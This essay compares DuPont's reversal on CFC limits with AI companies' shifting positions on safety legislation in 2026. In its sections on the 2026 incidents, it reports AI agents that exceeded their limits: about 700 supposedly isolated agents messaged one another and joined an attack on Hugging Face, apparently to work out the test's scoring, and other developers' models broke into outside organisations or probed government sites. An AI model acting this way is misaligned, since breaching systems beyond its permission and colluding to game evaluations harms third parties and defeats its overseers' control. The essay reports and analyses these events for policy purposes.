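DuPont's critics had unusually convenient evidence. Ground stations had measured total ozone overhead for decades, and anyone could compare the readings with the models. Chlorine monoxide tied the Antarctic loss to a particular chemical reaction. Experts could also estimate how much illness ozone loss would cause. The Los Angeles Times quoted estimates that each 1% fall in ozone could raise skin cancer rates by 5% to 7%, so a 3% fall might mean 15% to 21% more cases. By 1988 scientists had proved damage to the ozone layer, and people accepted that injury would follow without anyone having to trace a patient's cancer to CFCs.

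AI has no single measure of harm comparable to the depletion of the ozone layer. People worry that AI models will attack computer systems, help someone build a weapon, or escape human control, and each would need its own measure. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but how much harm follows depends on who uses it, how well others defend themselves, and whether the safeguards work. There is no agreed way to turn a test score into an expected number of deaths. If a criminal uses a model in an attack, investigators have to work out whether he could have carried it out without the model.

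The speed of the harm matters too. Ozone thinned gradually enough that a 3% loss could warn of worse to come. An AI catastrophe might have no such early stage, or the early stage might look like a series of minor accidents. If a company accepts a rule only after a catastrophe, the rule comes too late to prevent it.

Proof of something in between, as with ozone, would be more useful, and the incidents of 2026 provided some. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated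 from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google's models have also entered outside companies' systems during tests.

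These incidents showed that current models can get into real companies' systems when the developer intended only a test, and that more than one leading developer had failed to contain its models. Because these events were observed, they are in that respect better evidence than the projection DuPont acted on in 1986.

The evidence from the 2026 incidents resembles the evidence on the ozone hole in 1985, when scientists had a measurement but disputed its cause. The developers may have set up their tests badly, in which case better test environments would solve the problem. Or capable models may tend to go beyond their instructions whenever that helps them finish a task, in which case better test environments would only delay the problem. The evidence does not rule out either explanation. To do so, an experiment would have to show whether models behave this way under many different conditions,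 including ones that resemble ordinary use.

None of these intrusions was a catastrophe. They do not prove that a model would try to keep control of a system against determined opposition, or that it could. They also provide little evidence about weapons, where the worry is mostly about what people would do with a model's help. A sceptic can accept every fact in the reports and still think a disaster unlikely, much as DuPont accepted in 1987 that there was an ozone hole over Antarctica but denied an imminent hazard.

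AI companies also hold most of the evidence of harm. Government and university scientists measured ozone, so DuPont could not have kept their results private. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but if a victim does not notice an intrusion, the developer may be the only one who knows about it, if anyone does.

### Promises to pause

AI companies have made pledges similar to the 1975 one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

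DuPont had promised to act on evidence of harm, whereas these companies promised to act on evidence of danger. A company that keeps such a promise stops before anyone is hurt, without waiting for proof that may come too late. But it must give up revenue over a harm that has not happened, which is harder to justify to investors. Each company also sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, just as DuPont decided what counted as reputable evidence.

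Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own AI development, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

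Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A pause would then hurt the company badly and might not make the world any safer.

Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition removes the obligation in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If several developers are level, none has a significant lead, so all of them could adopt the same policy and keep developing. Anthropic also judges its own lead, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken its word. Senators could embarrass DuPont in 1988 because its pledge contained no such exception.

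DuPont's record gives Anthropic's argument some support, however. The 1975 pledge did not mention competitors, but DuPont acted on it only after governments had signed a treaty that would halve its competitors' output as well. While foreign producers could sell without limits, DuPont never found the evidence strong enough. Its promise may have depended on what its rivals did. Anthropic has put a condition of that kind in writing, which is more candid but commits the company to less.

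OpenAI paused work in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same. After further incidents involving its agents, it said it would halt other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It acted without proof of catastrophic harm, which DuPont did not do in the autumn of 1987. But a temporary halt costs much less than leaving a business, and a company that cannot keep its agents inside its own test systems has good reason to stop whether or not it has promised to.

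## The view that the CFC case is a poor guide to AI

DuPont gave up about 2% of its sales when it left the CFC business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models and little else, so a rule that banned their product would eliminate most of their business. A sceptic can point to several other contrasts. Each bears on a different explanation of DuPont's reversal, and a couple of them are weaker than they look.

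### One chemical among many

*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about oil companies. The firms that made CFCs also made many other chemicals, but an oil company would have almost nothing left without fossil fuels, so it fights regulation much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the oil companies than the CFC makers.

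CFCs were only 2% of DuPont's sales, which makes its own explanation, that it acted on the evidence, a weaker guide to AI companies. A promise to stop selling a harmful product is easier to keep when the product is a small share of sales. Even if DuPont was as principled as it claimed, the same principles might not persuade anyone to close a whole company. The commercial explanation is also a weaker guide, because a replacement for CFCs had to support one division, whereas a replacement for today's models would have to support all of OpenAI.

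The explanation from uneven rules holds up better. The firm switches when p, the chance of a domestic rule, exceeds (N − R)/(N − D). If ten times as much is at stake, all three profits are ten times larger and the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if profit from unrelated products is added to all three. So the firm in the invented example switches when p exceeds 0.375, whether the product is 2% of its sales or all of them.

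The expression leaves out the fear of ruin. If a strict domestic rule would bankrupt a company, the company should accept a mild common rule more readily than the expression implies. If the common rule would also bankrupt it, it will fight both rules.

The companies' positions on AI bills don't match how much they depend on AI, either. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, yet Google opposed SB 1047 and Meta consistently resisted regulation. Anthropic, which depends on its models for nearly all its revenue, endorsed SB 53. But SB 53 didn't threaten any company's business. Dependence should matter much more for a rule that stopped a company from training or selling its best model.

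### A business that is still growing

DuPont's CFC business was mature and only marginally profitable, so Maxwell and Briscoe think the company could gain by replacing it. AI companies have no comparable reason to want their present business to end.

Their sales are usually quoted as annualized revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In late September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

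The 2026 figures are uncertain. They come from unnamed people, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about Axios's number. That number is also hard to reconcile with a report in The Business Times, less than seven weeks earlier, that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. Growth of about 75% in that time is possible but would be extraordinary, and the two reports may have counted different kinds of income. None of these figures measures profit, but sales are clearly rising very fast.

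A cap at current levels, which was DuPont's first step, costs a company far more when its sales are growing fast. If CFC sales had been growing by 3% a year, a five-year cap would have left them about 14% lower than without it. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled in a year. At that rate, holding sales flat for one year would cost a company more than two thirds of the revenue it would otherwise have had the next year.

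Nobody has proposed capping an AI company's revenue, and the cost of a limit on its models' capabilities is harder to estimate. But growth makes lighter rules less of a burden, because an audit costs roughly the same whether the company takes in $20 billion or $70 billion. So growth is evidence against the commercial explanation and against expecting AI companies to accept hard limits, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept audits and reports.

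### National power

*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* reports that Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed limits on CFCs because they were major producers. But they were defending an industry's sales, and no great power regarded refrigerants as a strategic asset. By contrast, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, opens by claiming that the countries that harness AI successfully will shape the geopolitics of the century.

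That makes a treaty harder to get. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This suggests that governments, like DuPont, want a replacement before they accept limits. Most states also hesitate to regulate AI aggressively for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*.

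Both points weaken the explanation from uneven rules. DuPont could ask for a treaty that would bind ICI and Atochem, but an American AI company that fears Chinese competitors has no such treaty in prospect. A government that worries about losing the industry is also less likely to threaten it with strict rules, which lowers p.

However, an American AI rule would cover much more of its industry than an American CFC rule did, so a company might settle for it as its common rule. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times that calls for the two leading powers to cooperate. In 1985 American factories made only about 30% of the world's CFCs.

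Two days after that article appeared, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At best this resembles the Vienna Convention, which set no limits, and unlike the convention it is not a treaty.

### Who pays for the change

Refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe think this mattered politically as well as commercially, because no industry has much reason to fight a cost that is spread over many.

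Some users did fight restrictions under the Montreal Protocol. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas for sterilising soil and buildings, came under the treaty later than CFCs did. American farmers insisted that they could not do without it, although research had already indicated that it was fairly easy to replace. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* recounts that the treaty had until then exempted only essential uses that had no good alternative. The farmers' lobbyists got the exemption extended to any case where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by several years. One organised group of users was therefore enough to slow the phase-out of a substance that, like CFCs, had alternatives.

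A software company that has built its product on one AI model is more like the farmers than a refrigerator maker. If a rule took the model away, the company would lose an ability that it sells, which might hurt it more than paying a higher price for a safer model. This weakens the commercial explanation, because DuPont needed customers who would pay more, even if they complained. But most of the American bills so far would put their duties on developers and cost users almost nothing, and organised opposition has come mainly from the technology industry's own associations.

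### Who asked first

DuPont fought limits on CFCs for over a decade before asking for them, whereas AI companies asked for regulation in 2023 and then opposed specific bills. On this view, AI companies have no opposition to regulation in principle to reverse, since they already say that AI is dangerous and that governments should act.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. In 1980 DuPont broke with the Chemical Manufacturers Association to endorse the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites. That year it also helped organise the Alliance that fought the EPA's proposal on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont supported progressive environmental laws while resisting specific rules on a variety of its products. AI companies have also favoured regulation in general while opposing particular rules, as OpenAI did with the EU's AI Act.

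If anything, DuPont's general support meant more, because Superfund was a bill that would cost chemical companies money, whereas the AI companies that called for regulation in 2023 named no bill.

The order of events still matters if proof of harm explains DuPont's reversal. DuPont said it was unconvinced of the harm and would act once convinced. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning about extinction from AI before any serious accident had happened. If a company already accepts the danger and still opposes a bill, more evidence of the danger may not change its mind, because it objects to the bill itself. More evidence could still persuade legislators, which may be part of how proof affected DuPont.

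### Counting the producers

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production. Estimates of the number of AI producers vary. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, say that a handful of American companies lead the field. They cite Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, who estimates that probably about 30 organisations worldwide, and certainly fewer than 100, could gather enough computing power to train the most advanced models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also counts universities, nations and open-source communities, and finds a large and growing number of actors that no single party can coordinate.

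The smaller count is the better one for the most advanced models, and it resembles the CFC industry. Open-weight models weaken the resemblance because once a developer has published a model, other people can run it, modify it and pass it on. CFCs also keep leaking from old refrigerators, which is one reason the ozone layer is slow to recover, but that stock shrinks as people scrap the refrigerators. Copies of a model do not wear out, and they would still exist if its developer went bankrupt.

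A common rule would also be harder to enforce for AI. Customs officers could enforce the Montreal Protocol's import bans by stopping tanks of gas, but a model is a file that people can download. Hausenloy and colleagues would instead deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. This is the closest thing AI has to the treaty's trade measures, because chips are physical objects that are hard to hide in large numbers.

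Even so, a limit based on computing power quickly becomes outdated. A 2023 proposal would have prohibited training runs above about 10²⁴ operations outside its proposed institution. The FRONTIER Act, three years later, would regulate developers only from 10²⁶, a hundred times more. The 2023 proposal also called for lowering the threshold over time to address the opposite problem, since more efficient methods were expected to let smaller runs produce dangerous models. The Protocol's negotiators had an easier task, because a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage in any year.

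A firm's profit under the common rule, R, falls if open-weight models from countries outside the rule take some of its customers. If R falls from 85 to 75 in the invented example, the firm supports the rule only when p is above 25/40, or 0.625, up from 0.375. Companies that sell access to closed models therefore have a stronger reason than DuPont had to want foreign competitors covered, but they are less likely to get that.

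### The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI

Several writers nonetheless use the Montreal Protocol as a model for governing AI, and most of them draw a lesson about governments. Hausenloy and colleagues want a moratorium on developing advanced AI everywhere except at a single international institution. They cite the move from CFCs to HFCs as evidence that countries facing a common danger can restrict a hazardous technology and adopt a safer one. They expect the United States and a few other countries to impose national moratoria first and a treaty to follow. The ozone case followed roughly that order, starting with national limits on spray cans.

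The paper acknowledges that it does not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible. That is unfortunate, because the CFC case could be most instructive about feasibility. By the time governments negotiated in earnest, the largest producer had accepted that there should be a limit.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher uses the precedent more cautiously. He lists the CFC ban beside the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to show only that governments have done similar things to some extent, and he warns against concluding that a treaty on superintelligence would be routine.

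Commenting on Tom Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum post for the treaty's anniversary, one reader called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, few plants and simple replacements. Another replied that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country, and that governments could pause them for a while fairly easily if they wanted to. The second commenter is right about enforcement, at least for companies within one government's reach, but doesn't explain why the government would want a pause or why the laboratories would agree to one.

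In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) name the conditions that let the Montreal Protocol work: clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives, and financial arrangements for countries that would otherwise lose out. They add that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. But they overstate the consensus. Scientists in the 1980s had not settled even the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss, as IDOS's *World Ozone Day* points out. So an AI treaty may not need as much scientific agreement as people assume, though it would probably need something as frightening as the ozone hole.

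The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor draw their lesson from what happened after the Protocol was signed. According to the International Science Council, they think people have paid too little attention to how its institutions encouraged experiments and helped countries learn from them. Regular review of the limits seems to suit AI well, since nobody can write rules now for models that do not yet exist. But this lesson is about how to run a treaty that is already in place.

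Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the ozone case more narrowly, as a precedent only for the damage AI might do to the environment.

Of the similarities these writers cite, national action before a treaty is the most useful for predicting what companies will do, because it gave DuPont a reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules. A shared global risk is much less useful, because it also tempts each country to carry on while benefiting from the others stopping.

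### The warning about climate

Maxwell and Briscoe themselves warned against copying the ozone case in 1997, when many people expected the Protocol to serve as a blueprint for a climate treaty. They wrote that two conditions had favoured the ozone negotiations: the producers were pursuing their own long-term profit, and the costs were spread thinly over the industries that used CFCs. With climate change, they wrote, a few industries would bear concentrated costs, and everyone else would share the benefits.

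Their warning has proved fairly accurate. The International Science Council describes decades of climate diplomacy that failed to deliver the emissions cuts needed.

A strict AI rule looks more like climate policy on both counts. The leading developers have no obvious replacement product to profit from, and they would bear most of the cost of safeguards that benefit the public. This is the opposite of the situation Stigler described, in which regulated companies defend a rule because they gain from it. It suggests that profit alone will not lead a company to lobby for strict limits on its own models.

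Climate is an imperfect comparison for AI. Oil companies spent years disputing the danger of climate change, while AI executives have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. The AI laws passed so far are also more like a requirement to report emissions than a ban on drilling. An oil company can tolerate a reporting rule, so its opposition to a ban on oil would be a poor guide to how it would respond to the rule.

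### What one case can support

If DuPont were a random draw from all the companies that have made a hazardous product, and any reversal rate from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the rate after DuPont's one reversal would be two thirds. But the true rate would have a 90% chance of lying between 22% and 97%, a range so wide that the estimate is close to useless.

People also study DuPont precisely because it changed its position, so it isn't a random example. Grey and Segerie list companies that knew of a danger and carried on: cigarette makers, Ford with the fuel tank of its Pinto car, and the sellers of the painkiller OxyContin. Adding those three cases to DuPont's lowers the estimate from two thirds to one third. But Grey and Segerie chose their examples to illustrate indifference, so that figure is no more reliable, and the estimate depends almost entirely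 on who picks the cases.

A single case is more useful for showing how a change came about, particularly when it contains comparisons. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont and the European producers had the same long-term economic interests, and they all had access to the same science. Yet in 1986 DuPont asked for a cap while the Europeans held out for continued growth. One difference was that DuPont expected strict rules at home. This is fairly good evidence that the threat of domestic regulation can change a company's position, though the Europeans also still had spray-can sales to protect.

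If an AI company starts to support a specific rule soon after state laws become more likely, with no new product to sell and no new evidence of harm, the same mechanism is probably at work. The CFC case doesn't show how often that will happen.

Disagreement about DuPont's motives makes any prediction weaker still. Diplomats credited a new environmental conscience, and Mustafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, spoke of a new era of "environmental statesmanship". The producers credited the science, while Maxwell and Briscoe, like *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, give most weight to commercial interest. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time. By then the company had been using the phase-out as its leading example of corporate environmentalism, so the officials had some reason to describe it favourably.

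Each account of DuPont's reversal implies a different forecast for AI. In an invented example, the chance that a given company comes to support a costly rule in the next few years is 10% if DuPont acted to sell replacements, 70% if it acted to escape uneven rules and 40% if it acted on evidence of harm. Someone who weights these accounts at 60%, 20% and 20% puts the chance of support at 28%, while someone who swaps the first two weights puts it at 52%. They could agree on every fact about AI companies and still reach these different forecasts because they disagree about why DuPont reversed.

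Averaging may also be the wrong method. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives to point the same way, and that "all were necessary". They were writing about the treaty, not DuPont's decision, but if a company's support also requires several conditions to hold at once, it can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

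## What moved the companies in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether uneven rules alone can change an AI company's position. The company endorsed a state bill requiring outside audits two months before the Hugging Face intrusion of July, although press reports mostly treat its reversal as a response to the intrusion.

### Illinois, April to July

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI disasters, as Munis (2026) reported. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the bill's sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

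In mid-May Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the shield. She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill would help align state rules, and that some people mistook its silence on liability for agreement. This is a weak defence, because testifying for a bill without objecting to its most controversial clause helps that clause advance.

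The same week, OpenAI endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI's newsletter issue *Intelligence as a Utility* announced this along with the company's support for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill. The campaign group Fairplay responded to the KOSA endorsement on 13 May (*Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA*, 2026), which dates the announcement. Legislators announced SB 315 the same day, and the Senate was still debating it a week later (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). So OpenAI supported this bill while legislators could still change it, which it had not done with the EU code or the RAISE Act.

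SB 315 follows the California and New York laws and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Illinois was the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislators had dropped a similar requirement after the industry objected. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so OpenAI's endorsement did not commit it to any large cost soon.

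Proof of harm does not explain the May endorsement well. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, but that company officials had learned of it only weeks before September. If so, they did not know in May. There was evidence of danger, though. Washington was anxious about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. More than 30 members of Congress had signed a letter about AI and cybersecurity, and a White House adviser had suggested an "FDA for AI" before the chief of staff dismissed the idea. Two new polls had found overwhelming support for mandatory safety tests.

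OpenAI explained its support for SB 315 in the newsletter by saying that the bill closely mirrored the frameworks in California and New York and so moved the country towards a single standard. Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to aim for that uniformity. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported all three state laws and also supported overriding state laws on the same risks once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released the same day, called for Congress to build on the state laws. This is how a company would behave if it were willing to accept one somewhat stricter rule to avoid several different ones. Criticism of the liability shield probably affected the timing. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim left open whether OpenAI had a new appreciation of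 the stakes or Chris Lehane, who runs its public affairs, was responding to the political mood.

Lehane (2026) restated OpenAI's position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and five days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. He supported safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but warned that states which went beyond these would cause "policy creep". He argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security risks to federal experts.

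### The August request

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

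Engadget calls this a "surprising 180." The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, not SB 53 as Engadget says, because SB 53 did not exist yet. OpenAI had asked for another way to comply with SB 53, and *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, says it did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it lobbied against the law in 2025. Whichever description is fairer, OpenAI was asking in August for more than the law required, and The Next Web says no other large AI company had done that.

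The content of OpenAI's request suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face prompted it. The request's definition of a serious incident fits the break-in almost exactly, and according to The Next Web, Politico reported that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks, and OpenAI made its request 18 days later.

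The request would also have given California a duty that New York and Illinois lacked, the kind of divergence Lehane had called policy creep five weeks earlier. Fear of uneven rules therefore does not explain the request well. The jump in capabilities might explain why OpenAI asked for monitoring, but not why it defined the danger as a break-in at another organisation.

The intrusion may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that the danger was real, or it may have changed the company's position through costs alone. In the invented example, the firm supports the common rule once p, the chance of a domestic rule, passes 0.375. If an accident leads it to spend 12 a year on monitoring whatever the law says, its profit with no rule falls from 100 to 88. Its profits under the common and domestic rules stay at 85 and 60, because both would have required the monitoring anyway. The firm now supports the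 common rule once p passes 3/28, or about 0.11, even though its opinion of the rule hasn't improved.

As of August, OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models if California did nothing. By September it was saying that it already did expanded monitoring of training and testing, so the example may be close to the truth.

The Next Web collected several sceptical reactions. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could say its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who had followed the company's dealings over SB 53, found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The request also carried little risk for OpenAI because the legislature was in the last days of its session,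 and Politico thought it unclear whether any amendment could pass in time.

### Four bills and a call to Congress

OpenAI made its broadest statement on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national regulation before it adjourned in December, with requirements that depend on what a model can do. The law would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reports and national preparedness. It would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors.

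In September Lehane went further than he had in July. He wanted companies to promptly tell victims when a model breaks into their systems, and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI had asked in June for a federal override of state laws. Lehane neither repeated nor withdrew that request, and he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

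He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. SB 1119 requires safeguards for children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic genes, or the equipment for making them, to screen orders. Endorsing SB 813 was a change of position, since Lehane had said in July that states should not conduct technical reviews. He still preferred federal assessment but now wanted California to act until Congress did.

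The four endorsements are weaker evidence than they may seem. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the governor could only sign or veto them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of Lehane's post, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, or the day before, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The duties in AB 1405 fall mostly on auditors, and those in AB 1864 on gene-synthesis firms. Of the four, SB 1119 would most clearly impose duties on OpenAI, which had already supported it on 31 August (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*).

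OpenAI said it had reconsidered "some of these bills", without specifying which, after "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". Lehane cited as evidence Astra, the company's newest model, and research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He also cited an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". He did not mention Hugging Face by name. OpenAI justified its change with a forecast of danger, much as DuPont did in 1986.

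Six days later, at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. He had written in July that companies should face such a requirement, but had not tied it to a bill.

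| OpenAI's step in 2026 | Events shortly before it |
|---|---|
| April: supports a bill with a liability shield | SB 53 takes effect in January |
| 13 May: endorses audits in Illinois | criticism of the shield; alarm in Washington over Mythos |
| 3 June: asks for a federal framework that overrides state laws | Illinois Senate debates SB 315 |
| 15 July: warns states against adding requirements | Illinois enacts SB 315; OpenAI has not yet traced the intrusion |
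| 21 August: asks California to cover models in development | intrusion disclosed; employee letter; Hugging Face asks for a disclosure law |
| 9 September: endorses four bills and asks for national rules | Astra released; reports of more rogue agents; preparations for a share offering |
| 15 September: supports audits in the FRONTIER Act | its own call for national rules; midterm campaign under way |

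### Staff, shareholders and voters

In July, 1,134 AI insiders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking Washington for a way to slow the AI race. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has reason to listen when they sign such a letter. DuPont's reversal also began with its own scientists, though Joe Steed and Mack McFarland advised management privately, while the letter's signatories addressed the government in public.

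The letter fits the timing of OpenAI's August request but not its content, since OpenAI asked for monitoring and didn't mention slowing down in that post. Lehane came closer to the letter's position when he told the Guardian in August that a national law should include a way to pause. Google DeepMind staff also signed the letter, but Google made no similar request. One of them told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" That argument supports a common rule and closely resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

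OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public by early September, according to The Business Times. An offering could make a company want regulation, because investors dislike unpredictable laws and fear accidents, and because a company in the news for break-ins needs to look responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the August request might help OpenAI reassure investors. But investors also dislike costs and delays, so they could have pushed OpenAI not to make the request. Since the planned offering would fit either decision, it explains little until someone finds out what OpenAI's bankers and prospective investors asked for.

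*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, makes a more specific commercial argument. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A Mozilla report in September put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. OpenAI asked Congress not to use safety rules against open models, which seems to weaken von Thun's suspicion. But Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Many of the cheap open-weight models come from China, so chip limits could slow those rivals without any rule on open models, and OpenAI gives up less by supporting the exemption than it appears to.

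Public opinion was shifting. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). AI was a major consideration for voters in November, and they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

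The election came after OpenAI's reversal, so only the expectation of it could have been a cause, and there are signs that it was. In the same week in May that it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future, the super PAC that its president helped to fund. In August Lehane told the Guardian that he expected a national law early in 2027, when a new Congress would arrive. Three weeks later he asked the sitting Congress to act before then. OpenAI might have wanted a law sooner because it feared the new Congress would be stricter, or because it thought the danger was urgent.

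### The same events at five companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI went through much of this too. The California and New York laws and Illinois's audit bill were written for developers of their size, and only California's was in force during the summer, as the lawyer Tam sets out in *United States*. The four companies had the same elections ahead of them, and models from all but xAI are known to have broken into outside systems.

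| Company | Break-ins by its models | Binding rules it publicly supported | Other steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes, including Hugging Face | SB 315 in May; additions to SB 53 in August; four bills and federal audits in September | signed the September accord |
| Anthropic | yes, a fourth disclosed on 9 September | SB 53 in 2025; SB 315 in May | signed the accord; circulated a federal bill in November |
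| Google | yes | no new one apparent | agreed to federal testing before release; signed the accord |
| Meta | yes | no new one apparent | signed the accord |
| xAI | none apparent | no new one apparent | sued over Colorado's law; agreed to federal testing before release; signed the accord |

In September the heads of all five companies signed the accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal and outside audits. It creates no legal duty, so signing it is weak evidence of whether Google, Meta or xAI would accept one. The same is true of the testing agreements that Google DeepMind and xAI signed in the spring with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a paper on international standards, which Lehane praised. Press accounts of the autumn's bills mention no endorsement from Google,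 Meta or xAI, though any of them may have lobbied privately for or against particular bills.

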